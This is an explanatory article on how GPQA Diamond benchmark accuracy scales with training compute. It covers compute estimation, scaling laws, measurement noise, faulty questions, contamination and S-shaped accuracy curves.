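# How benchmark accuracy scales with training compute: the case of GPQA Diamond

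## GPQA Diamond, training compute and scaling laws explained

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to compare models. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions. Above about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations of training, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training computation. If one model scores 40%, a model trained with ten times the computation should therefore score about 52%, or about 24 more correct answers.

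If that rate is dependable, developers can predict how much computation a given gain in accuracy will require, but the rate means little if it is an accident of which models were on the chart. The measurements of accuracy and computation both have quirks. The reasons for expecting a regular relation between them come from separate research on the errors models make during training.

### The making of GPQA Diamond

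David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. Domain experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to the leaderboard summary from Steel.dev, a software vendor. Other PhD-level reviewers then checked them, according to AI-Radar's *GPQA* page. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25%.

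GPQA's makers tested whether the questions were "Google-proof" by giving them to skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes to search. AI-Radar describes these people as holders of PhDs in adjacent fields. They scored 34%, nine percentage points better than guessing. Experts answering in their own field scored 65%, or 74% after the makers discounted clear mistakes recognized in hindsight.

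Those scores are for the broader pool of GPQA questions, though people often quote them as if they applied to Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, Diamond includes only questions that the expert validators, but no more than one of three non-experts, answered correctly. This rule limits those non-experts' average score on Diamond to one in three. LabIndex, an online directory of benchmarks, lists the expert score on Diamond as 81.3%.

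The jump from 65% to 81.3% comes mostly from how the questions were selected. Suppose every competent expert knows the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right by luck. Each expert then scores 70%. If we keep only the 70 questions that one expert got right, that expert necessarily scores 100% on them. Another expert with the same knowledge would know 60 of the 70 and guess two or three of the other 10 correctly, scoring about 89%, so both scores rise without either expert learning anything.

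In practice, selection also improves the question set. Experts tend to miss questions with a wrong answer key or muddled wording, so dropping the questions they missed removes many of the faulty ones. Since 81.3% is well short of 100%, some questions that an expert had missed presumably stayed in. The 81.3% figure is still an unreliable estimate of how a human expert would score, because the experts who produced it also helped to choose the questions. By June 2026 the leading models had comfortably passed it, scoring 93–94% in LabIndex's listing.

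Epoch AI runs the test itself because, as it explained when it launched its benchmarking hub, the field otherwise relies on developers' claims about their own models (Epoch AI, 2024). Its instructions ask the model to think step by step and finish with a line that contains the word "ANSWER" and one letter. A model that cannot follow this format can score below chance, and several weak models did.

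### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Outsiders rarely have a direct count, so they estimate it, usually with a very short formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

$C$ is the training compute in FLOP. $N$ is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

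The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations needed for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four per parameter and brings the total to six.

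The short formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included these for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times those from the short formula.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a clean example. It has 405 billion parameters and read 15.6 trillion tokens:

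$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports the same training budget.

That model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. For such models, $N$ is the number of active parameters per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, states this rule explicitly, and Epoch AI also applies it. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, and it trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with active parameters and eleven times as much with all parameters.

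There is a second way to estimate compute, which starts from the machines. Multiply the number of chip-hours (converted to seconds) by the chip's peak speed, and then by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached in practice. Meta used 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips for Llama 2-70B. An A100 can do about 312 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation, which gives 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For a few models Epoch AI made both estimates:

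| Model | 6 × N × D | Chip time × speed × utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Llama 3-70B | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Two of the pairs agree to within 10%. For Llama 3-70B, the hardware estimate is more than 50% larger than the other. Its weak point is the utilisation of 43%, which Epoch AI guessed from what Meta had reported for a larger model. The two estimates would agree if utilisation were about 28%. Epoch AI used their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

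These figures cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, including instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Models tested on GPQA Diamond have normally been through both stages, so the chart plots the fully trained model's score against roughly the compute used for pretraining alone.

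### Reading a logarithmic axis

Training compute varies too widely to show clearly on a linear axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Google's PaLM. If Llama 3.1 405B were one metre along a linear axis, PaLM would be at 6.6 centimetres and GPT-3 at 8 millimetres, with all models trained with less compute crowded between GPT-3 and zero.

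On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. The step from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> is as long as the step from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, although the second adds ten times as many operations. The base-10 logarithm of training compute is 23.5 for GPT-3, 24.4 for PaLM and 25.6 for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B are about two steps apart, a factor of 120.

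Epoch AI's claim describes a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis is logarithmic and whose vertical axis, accuracy, is ordinary:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + 12 \times \log_{10} C$$

The constant $a$ sets the height of the line, and the slope, 12, is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the compute gains 12 × log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 3.6 points. Although the line is straight, each 12-point gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. If the first 12 points require nine extra units of compute, the next 12 require ninety.

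The same axis shows how much errors in the compute estimates matter. DeepMind's model Gopher comes out at 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP with the short formula and at 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> by Hoffmann and colleagues' count. The difference is a tenth of a step, or about one point of accuracy at Epoch AI's slope. The uncertainty is larger for GPT-4, whose parameter and token counts OpenAI has not published. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That interval is nearly three quarters of a step wide, or about nine points.

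### Loss, and the laws that predict it

The best evidence for a regular relation between training compute and performance is about loss rather than accuracy. Loss measures the model's average error in predicting the next token. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

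A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss, or its accuracy, from its size, data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained a large set of models, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$L$ is the loss, and $C$ is the training compute, assuming the developer splits it in the best way between model size and data. $C_c$ is a fitted constant, about 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, whose value depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.050</sup>, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Starting from 3.0, the loss falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The researchers found similar laws for model size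 alone, with an exponent of 0.076, and for data alone, with an exponent of 0.095.

A power law makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Epoch AI's claim is based on a different kind of chart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends reading such a line as a local empirical model, since its slope varies with experimental conditions. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws, and they knew that the lines must eventually level off, because a pure power law approaches zero loss and nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

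Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, wrote that limit into their formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. $E$, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The term with $N$ is the loss added by limited model size, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by limited training data. The other fitted values were $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28.

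The formula yields a recipe for spending a fixed budget. More parameters shrink the first penalty, but with $C = 6ND$ held fixed they leave fewer tokens and so enlarge the second. Replace $D$ with $C/6N$, set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero, and the minimum falls where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the compute budget, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using a tenfold larger budget to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement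 partly to Kaplan's group using one schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) in all runs, regardless of their length. This understated how well short runs could perform.

They tested their recipe with a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This took roughly as much compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. So even loss depends on more than total compute, and a chart with only compute on its horizontal axis doesn't show how each developer divided that compute between parameters and tokens.

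If every developer split compute well between parameters and training data, the predicted loss would depend on compute alone. The part of the loss above $E$ would be proportional to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, with an exponent of about −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute would cut that part by about 30%. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, a tenfold increase would lower the total loss from about 1.93 to 1.86.

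*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data, refitted the formula and disputed the published constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a more worrying result for forecasting. The Chinchilla formula describes the full set of original runs well, but when its constants are fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. The general pattern of falling loss with diminishing returns is much better supported than any specific loss predicted far beyond the compute range of the fitted runs.

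Both formulas predict loss rather than benchmark scores, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on the tasks people care about. Chinchilla's results suggest that it does on average. The formula puts its loss less than 0.06 below Gopher's, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of those subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

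## Checks on the benchmark: noise, faulty questions and the ceiling

Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU. A lead of that size on GPQA Diamond could be luck, because the test has only 198 questions, each worth about half a point. Before fitting a line to such scores, we should know how far off a single score can be and what besides knowledge of science can affect it.

### How much luck is in a score

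Think of the 198 questions as a sample from all the hard science questions that experts could have written. A model that would get a fraction $p$ of that larger pool right will do somewhat better or worse on any particular 198. The standard error gives the typical size of the miss:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{198}}$$

The standard error is 3.6 points at 50% accuracy and 1.4 points at 96%. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a measured 50% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 43% to 57%. At Epoch AI's slope, one standard error at 50% equals the gain from doubling the training compute.

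Developers and testers often run the test several times and average the results. This helps less than one might expect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of noise. Data variance comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Prediction variance comes from the model itself, which picks its words partly at random and so may answer the same question differently on another run. With $K$ runs, the variance of the average score is

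$$\frac{1}{198}\left(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right)$$

Repeating the benchmark reduces only the second term, the variation between runs. A model that always gave the same answer to each question would get the same score on every run, but that score would still depend on which 198 questions the benchmark contained.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which prediction variance is twice the data variance. A second run removes a third of the total variance, four runs remove half, and no number of runs removes more than two thirds. With those proportions, a model at 50% on GPQA Diamond would have a standard error of 3.6 points with one run, 2.5 with four and 2.2 with sixteen, with a floor just under 2.1. Epoch AI runs most models sixteen times, so more runs would reduce the error very little. Halving the floor would take four times as many questions.

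Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all models answer the same 198 questions. An unusually hard set lowers every model's score, so part of the data variance cancels when one model's results are subtracted from another's, question by question. For the same reason, an unusually hard or easy set should mostly shift a fitted line up or down and change its slope less.

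### Prompts, formats and servers

Testers also choose the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings.

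The required answer format matters more for weak models, because the scoring program gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. Epoch AI recorded average scores of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and 13% for open-mistral-7b. A model that guesses blindly but formats only 60% of its answers properly will score 0.60 × 25% = 15%. A rise from 15% to 25% may therefore come entirely from better formatting, with no gain in scientific knowledge. Including such models at the low end of a chart would make the line too steep.

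The largest effect Epoch AI found came from the choice of host, the company whose servers run the model. Several companies may host the same downloadable model, and when Epoch AI tested a handful of models through different hosts, averaging four runs each, every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests when busy, and others cut answers short. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, which is more than certain hosts allow. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers. It almost always resolves such errors before publishing scores, but not every tester has the time.

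### Developers' scores against independent ones

Developers choose their own prompts and settings, and they have an obvious interest in a high number. Epoch AI checked whether this inflates their GPQA Diamond scores. From each developer it took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself, among models released between 2023 and 2025, which gave eight pairs. It then computed

$$z = \frac{\text{developer's score} - \text{Epoch AI's score}}{\text{Epoch AI's standard error}}$$

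A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
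| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the eight is close to statistical significance. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare, and it found no sign that developers were reporting a majority vote over many attempts without disclosing it. Vals AI's separate runs of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick also gave scores within 0.7 points of the developers' figures.

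The test is lenient, though, because Epoch AI's standard error consists largely of noise from the choice of questions, and the developers used the same questions. OpenAI could have overstated GPT-5's score by four points and still passed. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess is 1.1 points. That might come from favourable settings or from chance, but it amounts to about two questions, which hardly matters on a chart where scores range over tens of points.

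Choosing only each developer's best model also left out the largest known mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over sixteen runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, but can't say which ones because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. A chart that mixes self-reported and independent scores can therefore contain an occasional error nearly as large as the effect of ten times more compute.

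### Faulty questions and the ceiling

The ceiling is the highest accuracy a perfect answerer could get. It is below 100% if some answer keys are wrong, because a perfect answerer would be marked wrong on those questions. The expert checks removed many questions with wrong keys, but experts can agree on a mistake or reach the intended option for a bad reason.

One way to find faulty questions is to check where the strongest models disagree with the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On a sound question, stronger models should choose the keyed answer more often. The audit flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models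 converged on the same option, which the key marked as wrong. In one case, they chose the option of examining every form of a molecule but giving priority to those most likely to be biologically active, which seems more a matter of professional judgement than of fact.

If all six keys are wrong and the other 159 are right, the ceiling is

$$1 - \frac{6}{165} \approx 96.4\%$$

On the full test that would mean about seven faulty questions. If only half of the flagged keys are wrong, the ceiling is 98.2%.

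This estimate could be too high or too low. No subject experts judged the six questions, and the audit treats every GPQA key as correct because nobody qualified was available to overrule it. The audit notes that GPQA's wrong options were meant to look plausible, so strong models may be falling for them. On the other hand, the method can't detect a bad key if strong models make the same mistake as the question's author, or if their answers scatter because no option is right. Across all benchmarks, the audit flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions it examined, or 4.6%. At that rate it would have flagged seven or eight from GPQA Diamond, so by this measure the expert checking has not made the set noticeably cleaner.

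Some questions also depend on their answer options. A question that asks for the best of four procedures may have a better, unlisted answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used annotators' ratings of a subset of Diamond questions to decide which were suitable for free-form answers. The annotators rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had more than one correct answer. A question can fail this screening and still work as multiple choice, because the test-taker only has to find the best option listed.

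A model can score above the ceiling because it can match a wrong key by guessing, by predicting the mistake that the author probably made, or by having seen the key before.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. GPQA Diamond is at risk because its questions are public. Vals AI, for instance, shows a sample GPQA question with its options on an open web page, along with five more questions and their worked solutions. Epoch AI puts its logs of models' answers behind a CAPTCHA to keep out bots that collect training text. It warns that exposure could inflate scores on any of its benchmarks and is most concerned about a mathematics test, but it does not estimate the effect on GPQA Diamond.

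Suppose a model would score 60% without memorisation but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 198 questions. It would have got 12 of those right anyway, so it gains eight questions, or four percentage points. Comparing developers' scores with independent ones can't reveal this gain, because the model has memorised the same answers whoever runs the test. Memorisation would also distort the relation between accuracy and training compute if models trained on more text had memorised more of the answers.

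The six flagged questions offer some indirect evidence against wholesale memorisation. A model that had memorised the answer key would give the keyed answer even where the key is wrong, but strong models converged on a different option. This doesn't rule out partial memorisation or training on similar questions, though the latter is harder to define as cheating.

### Recall or reasoning

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that GPQA Diamond measures highly specific expertise, although developers often present it as a test of reasoning. According to the piece, the makers selected questions that clever people from other fields could not answer, and these people would have scored higher than 34% if general cleverness were enough. On this view, a high score shows that a model has absorbed a lot of specialist knowledge.

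The objection is right that the questions require knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge is sufficient. In Vals AI's sample question, a solver must choose the energy gap that would let an experimenter distinguish two short-lived quantum states. This requires knowing that a state with a short lifetime has an uncertain energy, calculating the uncertainty from the lifetimes, and comparing it with the options. An outsider fails because they don't know about the uncertainty, but an expert who does can still make a mistake in calculating it.

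A better check is to give one model the same questions with and without time to think. Extra thinking adds no new facts to a model's parameters, so scores on a pure recall test should change little. Vals AI lists ten models in both modes, and nine scored higher with thinking, usually by four to eight points. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 79.6% to 85.9%, and Grok 4 Fast from 62.1% to 85.4%. The exception, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 81.6% to 76.5%, a drop of ten questions. Models with thinking mode off were still told to reason step by step, so the comparison probably understates what reasoning contributes. Some of the gain may also come from recalling facts more thoroughly. Scores clearly depend on both recall and reasoning, and most of these models could already answer more than 60% of the questions with only brief working.

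Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks a high score on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can solve other self-contained graduate-level science problems, and that people are wrong to infer more than that. His colleague Tom Adamczewski admits that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that got even 50% on such questions to have much larger effects on the economy.

### The scores at the top

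In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent set of test results, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. The same model scored 96.1% at a different effort setting, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. In Vals AI's final table, from September, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. A score of 96.3% means about seven wrong answers, which is also the number of faulty questions the audit would suggest. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be able to improve its score only by matching incorrect answer keys.

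Its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is two questions, too few to show which model is better. The case most favourable to the leader is that it gets right everything the other model does and a few questions more. If the two were equally good, each of those extra questions would be equally likely to favour either model. All five of five would favour the same model by chance about 6% of the time, and all six of six about 3%. So even in this case, the lead has to be at least six questions, or three points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The first fifteen models in Vals AI's table, from seven developers, are all less than six questions behind the leader.

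As a ranking of scientific ability, the top of the table is close to arbitrary, though the models in that group do differ in speed. On Vals AI's runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash took about 9 seconds to reach 93.9%, while MiniMax-M3 took more than four and a half minutes to reach 92.7%. Testers now rely less on the benchmark. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy evaluation, outside the company's main index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in the newsletter thezvi in November 2026, lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPQA Diamond is not among them.

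The test still separates models well at lower scores, since results in Vals AI's table range from 27% to 95%. The usable range for measuring the effect of compute runs from the 25% chance level to a ceiling somewhere above 96%. If accuracy rose in a straight line at Epoch AI's slope, it would cross that range after about six tenfold increases in training compute.

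## Theory: why accuracy should rise with compute, and along what curve

A straight line with Epoch AI's slope would eventually exceed 100%, so the true curve must flatten at the top. It probably flattens at the bottom too, since very weak models that follow the answer format all score about 25%. The usual account of benchmark scores, in which more training compute lowers the loss and lower loss raises accuracy, predicts that the curve flattens at both ends.

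### From compute to loss to accuracy

The first step is the power law with a floor that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, loss depends on compute alone, and Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, write it as

$$L = E + \lambda C^{-\eta}$$

$E$ is the same floor as before, $\lambda$ sets the size of the loss above it, and $\eta$ sets how quickly that part shrinks. If a small model is trained on far more text than in the best split, $\lambda$ rises but $\eta$ hardly changes.

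The second step, from lower loss to higher accuracy, is less obvious. Cutting the loss on a correct answer from 1.39 to 0.69 doubles that answer's probability, from 25% to 50%, but pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which concerns graduate chemistry. To test whether this average still predicts accuracy, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and evaluated them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss through size or through more training text. Loss only predicts scores this way when models share their training text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because changing either one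 changes the loss. Released models rarely share them, which is a good reason to plot accuracy against compute instead.

To turn loss into accuracy, researchers usually choose a logistic function, which is S-shaped:

$$A = b + \frac{c-b}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

$A$ is accuracy, $b$ is the chance level and $c$ is the ceiling. $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between $b$ and $c$, and $k$ sets the steepness.

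Accuracy would follow an S-shaped curve if each question had its own difficulty, meaning a loss below which models know the answer. At high loss, models know almost none of the answers, so accuracy stays near chance. It climbs quickly as the loss falls through the range that contains most questions' thresholds, then slows when only the hardest questions are left. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also treats a benchmark's accuracy as the sum of separate curves, one for each question, but describes the link between question difficulty and the overall formula as an open problem.

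Combining the two steps gives the accuracy slope:

$$\frac{dA}{d\log_{10}C} = k(c-b)\,s(1-s) \times 2.3\,\eta\,(L-E)$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of the distance from chance to ceiling that the model has covered. The part before the multiplication sign is the accuracy gained per unit of loss. It goes to zero at both ends because $s(1-s)$ does. The middle of the curve looks straight because $s(1-s)$ varies little there, from 0.25 at the halfway point to 0.21 when $s$ is 0.3 or 0.7.

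The remaining part is the loss removed by a tenfold increase in compute. With Chinchilla's exponents, it shrinks by about 30% with each such increase as the loss nears its floor. The curve is therefore steepest somewhat before accuracy is halfway between chance and its ceiling, and the upper half takes more compute than the lower half. Accuracy may even level off below the ceiling. With a chance level of 25%, a ceiling of 95% and $k(L_0-E)=2$, it would reach only 87% with unlimited compute. Krajewski and colleagues assume instead that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, except on faulty questions. The scores of about 96% on GPQA Diamond fit their assumption better, though those scores also depend heavily on training after pretraining.

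The slope depends on $\eta$, $k$ and the remaining loss, which all have to be measured, so this derivation alone cannot produce the number 12. A benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty will have a steep curve, because models master them at about the same level of compute.

The step from loss to accuracy is also the weaker of the two. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave the logistic formula each model's actual loss, so the first step added no error. The formula's predictions for 66 tasks were still off by 3.56 points on average, and its errors were around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. On some tasks, accuracy levels off or falls as models improve elsewhere. Two models with the same average loss can also be good at predicting different things. Hu and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict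 accuracy from the loss on individual tokens and the accuracy earlier in the same training run, which reduced the average error to 1.99 points.

### An S-curve with a slope of 12 points

Take a test with a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, and suppose for simplicity that accuracy is an exact logistic function of the logarithm of compute:

$$A = 25 + \frac{70}{1+e^{-0.686x}}$$

Here, $x$ is the number of tenfold increases in compute above the midpoint, where accuracy is 60%. The steepest slope of a logistic curve is its height times the coefficient of $x$ in the exponent, divided by 4. For this curve, that is 70 × 0.686 / 4 ≈ 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

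| Training compute (midpoint = 1) | Accuracy | Error rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.9% | 67.1% | −2.06 |
| 0.01 | 39.2% | 60.8% | −1.37 |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 51.6% | −0.69 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 2.06 |

Within a factor of 10 of the midpoint compute, the curve stays within half a point of a straight line that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. At a factor of 100, the gap is 3.2 points, about one standard error for a score on 198 questions. Scores from a handful of models would therefore not reliably show the bend, even if the models covered a ten-thousandfold range of compute.

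The bend matters more for forecasting. To go from 37% to 83%, a model has to start 12 points above chance and finish 12 points below the ceiling. On the S-curve this takes

$$\frac{2\ln(58/12)}{0.686} \approx 4.6$$

tenfold steps, while a straight line would need 46 / 12, or about 3.8. The difference looks small, but it amounts to nearly six times as much compute. The average slope over this stretch is 10 points rather than 12. Conversely, if models between 37% and 83% improve by 12 points per tenfold increase on average, the steepest part of their curve must have a slope of about 14.

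A symmetric S is only one possibility. Krajewski and colleagues fit accuracy directly to compute with

$$-\ln Q = \frac{a}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. They had considered a plain power law for accuracy, but that can only flatten as compute grows. On two of their benchmarks accuracy first sped up and then slowed down. Their formula does both, and it is steepest when $Q$ is 37%, well before halfway. With the same ceiling and the same steepest slope as in the example, going from 37% to 83% would take 4.8 tenfold steps: 2.0 to reach 60% and 2.8 for the rest. Someone who fitted a symmetric curve to the weaker models would expect the later gains too soon.

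How fast progress seems to be also depends on which column of the table we read. Measured in accuracy, progress slows after the midpoint, with successive gains of about 12, 9 and 6 points. But the error rate falls by 29% in the first of those steps and by about a third in each of the next two, so a chart of errors on a logarithmic axis would show no slowdown at all. The log-odds in the table are

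$$\ln\frac{A-25}{95-A}$$

the logarithm of the distance covered above chance divided by the distance left to the ceiling. They rise by 0.69 at every step, meaning that the ratio almost doubles. This regularity is built in, since a logistic curve is by definition one whose log-odds rise at a constant rate.

Log-odds are therefore the natural scale for comparing gains at different accuracy levels, but at high accuracy they depend heavily on the ceiling. A model at 94% is one point below a ceiling of 95%, which gives log-odds of 4.2, and three points below a ceiling of 97%, which gives 3.1. In this example, that difference equals the gain from 1.6 tenfold increases in compute.

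### The dispute over sudden jumps

Near the bottom of an S-curve, a developer could use ten times more compute and see almost no change in accuracy. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3–5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP did far better. GPT-3 also failed a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected a flaw in its basic design. PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later did better than chance on the same test without the redesign they had suggested.

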